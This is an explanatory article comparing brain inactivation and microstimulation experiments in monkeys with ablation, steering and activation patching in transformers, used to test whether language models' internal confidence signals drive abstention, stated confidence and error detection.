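# What brain inactivation and stimulation teach about testing uncertainty signals in transformers

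## Confidence signals and how researchers intervene on them

In the study of decision-making, confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its own answer or choice is correct. People can report their confidence in words, while monkeys and rats can show it by placing bets or by how long they wait for a reward. Large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce several numbers that resemble confidence, and researchers can often recover a similar number from a model's internal activity. It is harder to establish whether the model's behaviour depends on that activity, because this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. Neuroscientists have intervened on brains for decades by silencing and stimulating neurons, and they have encountered many of the ways in which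 the results can mislead.

### Measuring confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option's token can serve as the model's confidence. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, usually with a correction for length. They can also ask the model how confident it is and get a stated number such as "80% sure", or observe its behavior, especially whether it abstains when the instructions allow it to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating these outputs as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy while its stated numbers are not, or the reverse.

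Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected token probabilities, stated confidence and abstentions on the same questions. They turned hard factual questions into four-option multiple choice and recorded the probability that each of four models assigned to the option it chose. In a separate pass, they showed each model its own answer and had it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". After that, they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The order matters because confidence measured while a model can abstain may already reflect its decision to abstain.

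Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct, where "stated" covers whichever output the researcher has chosen to read. If a model gives 0.7 on every question and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and compares, within each bin *B*, the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

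$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its confidence averages 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.75 (45 right), a gap of 0.15. On the other 40, its confidence averages 0.6 and its accuracy is also 0.6 (24 right), so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the questions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. This figure depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the boundaries between confidence bins.

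A low ECE can also be worth very little. The model that gives 0.7 every time scores a perfect zero, and its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. What it lacks is discrimination: how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, whatever its average level. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly picked correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one:

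$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^{+})>\hat{s}(x^{-})\bigr)$$

Here *ŝ* is the confidence score, *x*⁺ is a question the model got right, and *x*⁻ is one it got wrong. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of the two, and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

In practice, ECE can improve without AUROC improving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was also concentrated at high values among wrong answers. When they trained one of the models with a reward for good calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The training had mostly moved the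 few confidence values the model used most often closer to its average accuracy. An intervention on internal activity could also lower ECE without improving AUROC, which is a reason to report both measures.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The text enters as a row of vectors (lists of numbers, often thousands long), one for each token position, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, the residual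 stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h′* is the stream after attention has made its addition. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' contributions, a researcher can subtract one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the stream before each component reads it. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it roughly multiplies every contribution by the same number. But an intervention changes that input. When a researcher removes a large vector from the stream, the rescaling enlarges what remains, so removing one signal slightly changes the strength of all the others.

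To find out what the stream contains, researchers train probes. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts some variable from internal activity:

$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$$

To probe for confidence, the researcher records *h* on many questions, labels each question by whether the model answered it correctly, and fits the weights *W* and *b* (*g* turns the result into a prediction). If the probe predicts correctness well on new questions, the variable is decodable.

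Even if a probe can predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct, the model may not use that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later component using it. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with correctness, such as the question's topic. Training the probe on random labels is a useful check on whether it is flexible enough to find patterns in noise, but it does not test whether the model uses the information.

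In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet removing the depth direction there did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. Further tests showed that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention goes, so despite the ablation result, "decodable but unused" was too strong a description, even for a toy model with one attention head per layer.

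Probes can also miss positions that affect a model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image-processing transformers that count objects, some middle-layer positions could flip the model's answer although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, positions with an easily decodable count no longer affected the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a probe for truthfulness in a language model and found that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that change the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists are familiar with this problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the two fields' methods, note that recent recordings, especially in mice, have found many kinds of information almost everywhere in the brain, often in places with no demonstrated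 role in the behaviour.

### Silencing, stimulating and replacing

The oldest causal test is to take something away. In animals this is inactivation: silencing neurons, reversibly or permanently, by drug, light, cold or lesion. He and colleagues set it beside ablation in artificial networks, which removes a component's or direction's contribution or replaces it with an average. To ablate the direction *w* that a probe has found, the researcher subtracts from *h* the part of it that lies along *w*:

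$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

Ablating a direction in a transformer is a good match for silencing a patch of cortex, though it is far more selective and removes its target completely. Silencing suppresses every signal those neurons carry, whereas ablating a direction leaves the rest of the vector intact. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used one of the finest tools available for monkeys, much more precise in space and time than drugs or cooling. They gave neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, a gene for a light-sensitive pump, and then shone a weak red laser through an optical fibre onto clusters of neurons within about half a millimetre of its tip. Even so, the activity they recorded around the fibre during the task fell by only a third on average. A null result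 is hard to interpret in either field, because other pathways may carry the same information or the system may compensate for the loss (called self-repair in transformers).

The opposite test, microstimulation, adds activity by driving a small cluster of neurons with a weak electrical current. It works well in MT because neighbouring neurons there prefer the same direction of motion, so the current acts rather like extra evidence for that direction. In the experiments that Fetsch and colleagues review, stimulated monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often and faster. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is steering, which adds a chosen vector *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the residual stream.

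$$\tilde{r}=r+\alpha v$$

Kumaran and colleagues built such a vector for confidence from 25 questions the model answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence. They used only correctly answered questions so that the contrast would reflect confidence rather than correctness. They then subtracted the low group's average activity from the high group's and scaled the difference to 3% of the stream's typical size, with *α* between 0.5 and 2.

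Microstimulation resembles steering less closely than inactivation resembles ablation. An experimenter placing an electrode chooses a location and can only hope that the neurons around it share a meaning, whereas steering lets a researcher choose the meaning, or at least a statistical stand-in for it. Current can also travel backwards along nerve fibres and silence some neurons while exciting others, and its electrical noise makes it hard to record neural activity during stimulation. Steering avoids these problems, but like microstimulation it risks pushing the system outside its natural range, the set of internal states it reaches on ordinary inputs.

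Activation patching has almost no counterpart in animals. The researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and measures the change in output. If *M* is some score of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer, the effect of patching the components *S* on input *x* is

$$s_S(x)=M\bigl(f(x)\bigr)-M\bigl(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde{h}_S]})\bigr)$$

where *h̃* is the activity brought in from elsewhere. A swap is a patch that gives one question the internal state recorded on a different question. For confidence this is an attractive test, since one can hand a hard question the state of an easy one and see whether the model stops abstaining. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe patching as analogous to optogenetics, the control of neurons by light. As causal tools the two do belong together, but light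 can only turn neurons up or down. It cannot write in the full pattern of activity from another trial. Perhaps the closest approach is the false-memory experiment, in which researchers reactivate the cells a mouse used in one place while the mouse is somewhere else. That restores which cells fire, and not much about how.

| In animals | In transformers | What the researcher does | What a clear effect suggests |
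|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivation | Ablation | Takes activity away | The behaviour needed that activity |
| Microstimulation | Steering | Adds activity | The added activity is enough to shift the behaviour |
| Almost nothing | Patching and swaps | Puts one run's state into another | The replaced state carries something that sets the two outputs apart |

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing activity tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour suffers without that activity. Stimulation, steering and swaps test sufficiency in a weak sense, meaning whether changing the activity is enough to change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use a stricter sense for circuits, which are groups of connected components within a model. They count a circuit as sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activity from a corrupted input. Few circuits pass both the necessity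 and sufficiency tests while staying small, and they say a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

Necessity or sufficiency alone doesn't show that the system normally uses a signal as confidence. A component can be necessary because it keeps other circuits working (a permissive role) rather than because it supplies the information itself (an instructive role). Activity can be sufficient because a strong enough intervention forces the output through a path that ordinary inputs never take.

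Even together, inactivation and stimulation don't establish that a circuit computes confidence. If a monkey reports its confidence by looking at a target, silencing the neurons that move its eyes abolishes the report and driving them produces one, but nobody would conclude that those neurons compute confidence. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) note that finding a necessary and sufficient circuit in the brain has often left open what the circuit does. A dissociation is more informative, for example an intervention that changes how often the system opts out without changing the accuracy of its answers.

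### What is easier in a transformer

Neurons respond differently even to exact repeats of a trial, so animal researchers have to compare averages. Fetsch and colleagues tested two monkeys over 23 sessions, with the laser on for a random half of the trials, and the animals' behaviour shifted over tens of minutes within sessions. A transformer that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so each question can serve as its own control. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so it cannot learn to compensate for an ablation, and anything that offsets the ablation has to happen within that run.

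Researchers can also observe every unit in a transformer if they have its weights. Kumaran and colleagues measured the outputs of four models but steered only Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

Interventions on a transformer have to target the right layer and token position, much as interventions on a brain have to come at the right time. Fetsch and colleagues started the laser 20 milliseconds after the moving dots appeared, to affect the neurons while they were supplying evidence. In a transformer, a change to a middle layer at the last token of the question comes before the model has produced an answer. The same change made after the answer can affect only what the model writes next, such as its stated confidence. An experimenter who picks the wrong layer or position may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the signal doesn't matter.

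### How animals report confidence

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so experimenters have them bet on their answers. In the version Fetsch and colleagues used, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots and judges whether they are drifting left or right overall. It answers by looking at one of two targets, and a correct answer earns a large drink of juice. On a random half of the trials, a third target appears before the monkey responds. Choosing this target, the sure bet, guarantees a smaller drink. A monkey that follows its confidence should take the sure bet when it thinks it is too likely to be wrong. For instance, if the guaranteed drink were 70% as large as the risky one, the monkey should take it when its confidence is below 0.7.

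The monkeys took the sure bet most often when the motion was weak or brief, which alone could mean they had learned which displays are difficult. But at the same strength of motion, they were more accurate when they had declined the sure bet than when they had no such option. If they had gone by the display alone, or opted out at random, their accuracy should have been the same in both cases. They were evidently opting out on trials where their own judgement was less reliable.

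The other common method uses waiting time. The animal, often a rat, makes its choice and then must wait for a reward that comes after an unpredictable delay, and only if the choice was correct. The animal could use that time to start a new trial, so it does better to wait longer when the choice was probably right. On a few correct trials, the experimenter withholds the reward and measures how long the animal waits before giving up. This gives a graded measure of confidence on each of those trials, whereas the sure bet gives only a yes or no.

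Experiments of this kind inspired Kumaran and colleagues' abstention test, which closely resembles the sure bet. Instead of offering a reward such as juice, the prompt just told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry, so the researcher has to estimate from behaviour the point at which a model switches between answering and abstaining. Animal reports directly show only discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks an animal's choices. Measuring calibration from them requires an assumption about how much the animal values juice or time.

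Researchers disagree about how much an intervention can prove. Some conclude from the experiments that internal confidence drives behaviour in models much as it does in animals. Others argue that a successful intervention may have worked through an abnormal route, in which case it shows what the system can do when manipulated but little about what it ordinarily does. A third view is that when silencing a signal leaves behaviour unchanged, this proves little about whether the system was using it.

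## The case that internal confidence drives behaviour

If a monkey opts out of a decision because its internal confidence is low, altering the neural activity behind that confidence should change how often it opts out. The size of the change should be predictable from the measured shift in the monkey's choices, because the same activity guides those choices. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues tested this prediction in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014), and their experiment sets a standard for judging the newer work on language models.

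### Stimulating the evidence for a decision

Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots in the sure-bet task. On a random half of trials, a weak current (5 to 10 microamps) flowed through an electrode in MT, or in the neighbouring motion area MST, while the dots were on the screen. Fetsch and colleagues placed the electrode where nearby neurons shared a preferred direction, and collected 53,134 trials at 63 sites. The current did not affect which answer earned juice, so the monkey got nothing if the dots drifted left and the current led it to answer "right". The sure bet appeared only after the dots had been gone for at least half a second, which encouraged the monkey to reach a decision on every trial before it knew whether it could opt out.

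Stimulation made the monkeys take the sure bet slightly less often. They could have taken it more, because an electrode produces activity that no visual scene does, and they might have treated those trials as odd. Without stimulation, a plot of sure bets against motion strength, running from strong motion one way to strong motion the other, forms a bell that peaks where the monkey's choices split evenly. The larger effect of the current was to shift this whole bell sideways. The monkeys opted out less when the dots moved in the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, and more when the dots moved the opposite way. They were now least sure when weak opposing motion roughly cancelled the current. The curve showing how often they chose the preferred direction also shifted, and across sessions the two shifts were closely related (a correlation of 0.87).

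If the experiment had shown only that stimulation changes sure bets, several explanations would have fit. If the current had forced the monkey's eyes to one target on a tenth of trials, regardless of what it had seen, choices would have shifted, but sure bets would have fallen by about a tenth at every motion strength, and the bell-shaped curve of sure bets would have stayed centred in the same place. A current that made the monkey more cautious would have raised that curve without shifting choices. One that scrambled the motion signal would have produced extra sure bets for strong motion, where the monkey is normally certain. A change in the evidence itself should shift both the choice curve and the sure-bet curve in the same direction by the same amount, so measuring one shift roughly predicts the other. It is hard to see how any of the other explanations would produce matching shifts.

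Two other results fit this reading. The current shifted the choice curve equally far whether or not the sure bet was available. Even under stimulation, the monkeys were more accurate on trials where they declined the sure bet, so they were still distinguishing their better decisions from their worse ones.

Fetsch and colleagues also checked that the monkeys could report a loss of confidence. At eight sites they raised the current to 75 microamps, enough to spread to neurons with other preferred directions and blur the motion signal. Accuracy fell, and sure bets rose from 45% to 49% of trials. In another 42 sessions they used no stimulation and instead added real motion to the display on half the trials. Both curves shifted much as they had under the weaker current.

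The most demanding part of the argument is a model. It assumes that the brain adds up noisy evidence *x* over time, that the sign of *x* determines the choice, and that the monkey takes the sure bet when its odds of being correct are too low:

$$\text{average growth rate of } x = k\,(C+\Delta C),\qquad \text{sure bet if } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}<\theta$$

Here *C* is the strength of the motion, *k* is a constant, and *ΔC* is the amount the current adds to *C* (zero on trials without stimulation). The probability of being correct, *p*, depends on *x* and on how long evidence has been accumulating. The researchers estimated the effect of the current from the sure bets alone, then used it to predict the left-right choices on stimulated trials, which they had not used in the estimate. The predictions were close. The current had the same effect as raising motion strength by about 11 percentage points,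 as if another 11 dots in every hundred had started moving in the preferred direction. The criterion *θ* was 0.609, or about a 65% chance of being correct, both with and without stimulation. Letting the current change *θ* did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

The match was imperfect, because stimulation made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion and slightly lowered the peak of the bell, while added visual motion did neither. The model explains both effects by assuming that the current adds noise. Noise scatters *x* away from zero and into the region where the monkey feels safe to answer, so it can reduce both sure bets and accuracy. But as *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* points out, the researchers inferred this noise from behaviour and did not measure it in neurons. This is the weakest part of the account,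 because the explanation depends on a free parameter. Fetsch and colleagues also could not rule out that the monkeys noticed the current, although Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, found that monkeys seem to need special training to detect stimulation beyond the early visual cortex.

Silencing the neurons should have the opposite effect, and in the later laser experiment it did. On trials where the light cut activity by more than about 45%, Fetsch and colleagues found that choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 percentage points of motion strength, and the bell moved by 2.9. Both effects are small, and the second is barely significant (*p* = 0.03), but they are in the predicted direction and similar in size.

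MT neurons carry evidence about motion, though, and nobody thinks of them as confidence neurons. The monkey experiments show that opting out follows an internal estimate of being correct, and that experimenters can raise or lower this estimate by changing its inputs. The experiments don't isolate the estimate itself. Researchers have tried to intervene directly on such an estimate in language models.

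### Making a model abstain

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues has four phases and analyses GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to analyse. The 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA, and each had one correct option, one similar wrong option, one dissimilar option and one unrelated option.

In Phase 1 the models had to answer. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it for better calibration, using another 1,000 questions. This changes the spread of the probabilities but not their order. In Phase 2 the models could also abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

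Confidence from Phase 1 predicted which questions GPT-4o would skip. On a common scale, its effect was about ten times that of each of three other predictors: the question's difficulty, how easily relevant text turned up on Wikipedia, and the strongest feature of the question's wording and topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and it shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as confidence rose. The other models showed the same general pattern.

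Phase 3 was the intervention, on Gemma alone. The steering vector came from activity at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, with abstention available. The researchers sorted questions into the high- and low-confidence groups behind it by a margin, the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of abstaining:

$$m=\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,4\}}C_i-C_{\text{abstain}}$$

They drew the 25 questions in each group from the 75 at that end of the ranking, balancing the groups so that neither favoured a particular option number. Confidence averaged 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group, and the probability of abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. They then steered Gemma in both directions on 500 other questions.

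Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect was largest at layer 31 of 62, well before the output, and grew steadily with the strength of the vector in both directions.

Accuracy changed as one would expect if confidence had changed. When pushed towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. That is about 20 correct answers per hundred questions in the low-confidence condition and 50 in the high-confidence condition. The extra 59.5 answers per hundred questions therefore included about 30 correct ones, an accuracy of roughly 51%. The questions Gemma still answered when pushed towards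 low confidence were only a little easier for it than the ones it gave up, and it would have got about half of the latter right.

### Testing the mediation analysis

Steering could have reduced abstention by raising the model's confidence, or by making it more likely to answer at any given level of confidence. To distinguish between these, Kumaran and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate variable. One regression estimates how much the intervention changes the intermediate variable, another estimates how much that variable changes the outcome, and the product of the two estimates is the indirect effect.

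They used two intermediate variables, confidence redistribution and policy shift. Confidence redistribution is the change in the margin *m* from its unsteered value on the same question. Policy shift is the change in the predicted chance of abstaining at a fixed level of confidence in the best answer. Redistribution accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and policy shift for 26.2%. The share due to redistribution barely changed when they controlled for question difficulty. They concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged. If so, the decision rule corresponds to the monkeys' criterion, which also stayed the same.

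The trouble is with the first variable. Gemma ran under greedy decoding, meaning that it always output the most probable option, and so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. That is the same as saying that it abstained when the margin was negative. Since the unsteered margin on a question is fixed, the outcome follows from the mediator:

$$\text{abstain}\iff m_{\text{steered}}<0\iff \underbrace{m_{\text{steered}}-m_{\text{baseline}}}_{\text{mediator}}<-m_{\text{baseline}}$$

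The mediator nearly determines the outcome, since whether the model abstained on a question follows from the question's starting margin and how far that margin moved. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change this because it preserves their order. The mediator and outcome were therefore bound to be strongly related, whatever the steering vector represented.

The relation is mechanical, as the averages show. Without steering, the average probability was 0.37 for Gemma's best answer and 0.25 for abstention, a margin of 0.12. Steering raised the margin by about 0.11 per unit of strength. At a strength of −2, the average margin should therefore fall to about −0.10, and Gemma should abstain on most questions. At +2, it should rise to about 0.34, and abstention should become rare. Both predictions held. But a vector that only made the token "5" (the code for abstaining) more or less probable would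 have moved the margin in the same way, and the same analysis would have counted its effect as confidence redistribution.

Policy shift is hard to interpret for a different reason. It is defined as a change in the chance of abstaining, and on the fitted slope it moved by only about 1.5 percentage points across the steering range. Yet the analysis attributes to it about a quarter of an effect of 59.5 percentage points, because the regression gives a very small change a very large coefficient. The shares also aren't parts of a whole, since they add up to around 130% with the remaining direct effect included. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in a model of this form. The percentages are best read as a description of how the output probabilities changed.

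The researchers built the steering vector from the margin between answering and abstaining, in a prompt that offered abstention, and then used it to change whether the model answered or abstained. Using the same context for both was reasonable, because a vector tends to work best in the context it came from. But the direction they found could represent "answer rather than abstain" as easily as "I probably know this". Restricting the two groups to correct answers removes differences in accuracy but not this ambiguity. The steering result shows that a direction in the middle layers controls abstention over a wide range, but other evidence is needed to establish whether that direction represents confidence.

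### What the other phases add

Some of that evidence comes from the same study. Phase 1 gave the models no option to abstain, so the confidence measured there cannot reflect a decision to abstain, yet it still predicted abstention in all four models.

Kumaran and colleagues considered this distinction when they analysed Phase 4, in which the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, abstention correlated strongly with confidence measured during Phase 4 (−0.91) but only weakly with the threshold (0.11). The researchers took this to mean that the Phase 4 probabilities already reflected the decision. When they used Phase 1 confidence instead, abstention correlated with both confidence (−0.69) and the threshold (0.63). The same reasoning counts against the steering mediator, because it also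 comes from a run in which the model could abstain.

Phase 4 changed the threshold for abstaining, but confidence measured in Phase 1 still predicted which questions the models skipped. There would be no particular reason for this if the models abstained because of a question's topic or phrasing, although a new threshold might still change how often they abstained overall. For GPT-4o, adding Phase 1 confidence to a regression that contained only the threshold raised the pseudo-*R*² from 0.11 to 0.24, and difficulty, retrievable text and wording added little.

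The models didn't follow the rule literally. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. GPT-4o gave too much weight to its confidence relative to the threshold, while Gemma gave too little. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that produced 100% abstention at the top threshold. This is a little awkward because Gemma was the only model they steered. A model may have a confidence signal but use it only when the prompt is phrased in the right way.

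Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the regression controlled for the probability of the chosen option. It did so although it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than that probability did. This supports the view that internal confidence drives behaviour, because a model that relies on an internal estimate should act on it even when the estimate is wrong.

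The phases partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Phases 1, 2 and 4 measure confidence cleanly but never change it, whereas Phase 3 changes something that may not be confidence. Probes connect the two kinds of evidence. In Gemma's Phase 1 activity, at the same kind of token where the researchers later steered, probes explained 58% of the variation in the chosen option's probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The evidence still lacks a test of a vector made from that Phase 1 activity, before abstention was an option, and then applied in Phase 2. If this vector changed abstention as much as the original did, most of the doubt about whether the original changes confidence would disappear.

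### Tracing stated confidence to its source

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, avoided much of this difficulty by intervening before the model had been asked for its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer. The answer was followed by a newline, instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes, and the word "Confidence" with a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

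In a transformer of this kind, a token's state cannot depend on later tokens, so the newline's state can reflect the question and answer but not the request for a rating. If the model computes its confidence only when asked, changing the newline's state should have little effect on the rating, or at most a nonspecific one. If the model routinely evaluates its answer and stores the result, the newline is a plausible place to store it. A vector that changes the rating when applied at this position is also unlikely to encode only a preference for the words "Almost certain", because the model has not yet processed the list of classes.

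The researchers tested the newline in five ways and gave the token immediately after it the same treatment.

| Intervention | What the researchers changed | Result at the newline | Result at the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a high- or low-confidence vector | Rating rose or fell, most at layers 21–25 | No effect |
| Patching | Restored the original state after corrupting the answer | 24.3% of the lost confidence returned, at layer 25 | −1.4% |
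| Mean ablation | Replaced the state with an average over other questions | Partial disruption, greatest at layer 25 | No effect |
| Swap | Inserted the state from another question | Rating moved towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | No effect |
| Attention blocking | Stopped the final colon from reading the token | First token of the rating changed on about 21% of trials, at layers 30–36 | About 10% |

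For the patching experiment, they chose 200 questions on which Gemma had given high confidence ratings and replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other answers. This removed the information about the answer, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline alone recovered 24.3% of the difference between the corrupted and original ratings. Restoring the final colon recovered almost all of it, but only after layer 30, and this was bound to happen because the model's output is computed from that position. It is more telling that, in every type of experiment, the newline mattered at earlier layers than the colon did.

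A quarter is well short of a full recovery, but the corrupted answer was still feeding into every other position, so the one restored vector was competing with a lot of bad information. Even a larger recovery would not rule out the possibility that patching in the newline's original state restored the *answer* ("Paris", say) and let later layers evaluate it afresh.

Kumaran and colleagues took 400 high-confidence questions and replaced each one's newline state with that of a low-confidence question, then did the reverse with 400 low-confidence questions. As a control, they gave the same questions states from others with *similar* confidence. Both kinds of swap bring in a different question and answer, and the researchers matched the questions and answers for length. If the newline held only the content of an answer, both kinds should have done the same general damage. Instead, the ratings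 moved towards the confidence of the question that supplied the state, by more than the control swaps could explain. Much as in the monkey experiments, the behaviour changed in the direction that the meaning of the altered signal predicted. The swaps cannot distinguish confidence from something that usually goes with it, such as how well known the subject of the question is.

The researchers then traced the signal's route by blocking attention between tokens, this time using a very short prompt that asked for a single digit. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline changed the digit on about 21% of trials. Blocking it from attending to the question and the answer changed the digit on about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did, so the colon was evidently not computing confidence from scratch. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed the digit on about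 20%, with the largest effects at layers 22 to 28, six to eight layers earlier than for the colon. These results indicate that the signal passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

The results were less clear in the full prompt. Blocking the colon from attending directly to the newline had no effect, probably because information could travel through any of the hundred or more instruction tokens in between. When the researchers blocked every later token from attending to the newline, ratings changed on 20% of trials. Another test showed more clearly that the newline relays information. Blocking every later token from attending to the last token of the answer changed half the ratings, but only 20% changed when the newline alone could still attend to it.

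A similar pattern at the newline appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, with sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and with a rating from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, patching and swaps worked but ablating the newline had no effect, perhaps because the reasoning text held the same information.

### Readable but inert

The result at the next token along may be the most important in the study. Steering, restoring, ablating and swapping the activations there had no effect, even though probes could read the model's confidence from them and tell right answers from wrong ones, as they could at many positions in the prompt. A researcher with only a probe would have had good reason to call those activations a confidence representation.

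Cicmil and Krug describe a similar case in vision. When both eyes see the same pattern, but with light and dark reversed in one eye, neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to the offset between the two images, yet the viewer sees no coherent depth. The neurons carry information that apparently doesn't contribute to perception.

In the language model, the inert token also serves as a control for the interventions themselves. If altering the residual stream changed the ratings only by disturbing the model in some general way, interventions at either token should have changed them. The two tokens are adjacent, they received the same interventions, and Kumaran and colleagues found that these moved the states at both positions by similar amounts relative to natural variation. The monkey experiments have no control quite this clean, because an electrode moved to neighbouring neurons will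 usually reach another working part of the visual system.

The token after the newline can be called inert only on its own. If confidence reaches the colon through a hundred tokens of instructions, this token could be one of many that carry it, each too minor to matter when changed alone. The results show that not everything readable is important, but they don't prove that this token never contributes.

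### Detecting errors

A stated rating is a fairly undemanding kind of behaviour, and it would mean more if the same signal affected something else the model does. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this by showing Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asking whether each was correct, yes or no. Gemma said yes to 98% of its correct answers and also to 68% of its wrong ones. It is heavily biased towards agreeing with itself, but it can tell the difference to some extent. The usual measure of that ability is *d′*:

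$$d'=z(\text{yes}\mid\text{correct})-z(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. A model that says yes equally often to right and wrong answers scores zero, however agreeable it is. Gemma scored 1.67.

The researchers then repeated the corrupt-and-restore experiment on 1,000 questions. *d′* was 1.17 with the answer intact and 0.09 with it corrupted. Restoring the newline after the answer at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, a recovery of about 74%. That is three times the share of stated confidence recovered in the earlier study, although the two figures are on different scales and a yes-or-no verdict may be easier to restore than a choice among ten classes. The token after the newline and another several tokens later again contained readable information about the coming verdict, but restoring them did not recover any of the lost *d′*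 at any layer.

The ablation results were less straightforward. Replacing the newline's state with an average left error detection intact at every layer, changing *d′* by no more than 0.062. Ablating the last token of the answer abolished error detection at layer 22, but by layer 30 it did little harm. When Kumaran and colleagues ablated both together at layer 27, *d′* fell to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they ablated the answer token alone.

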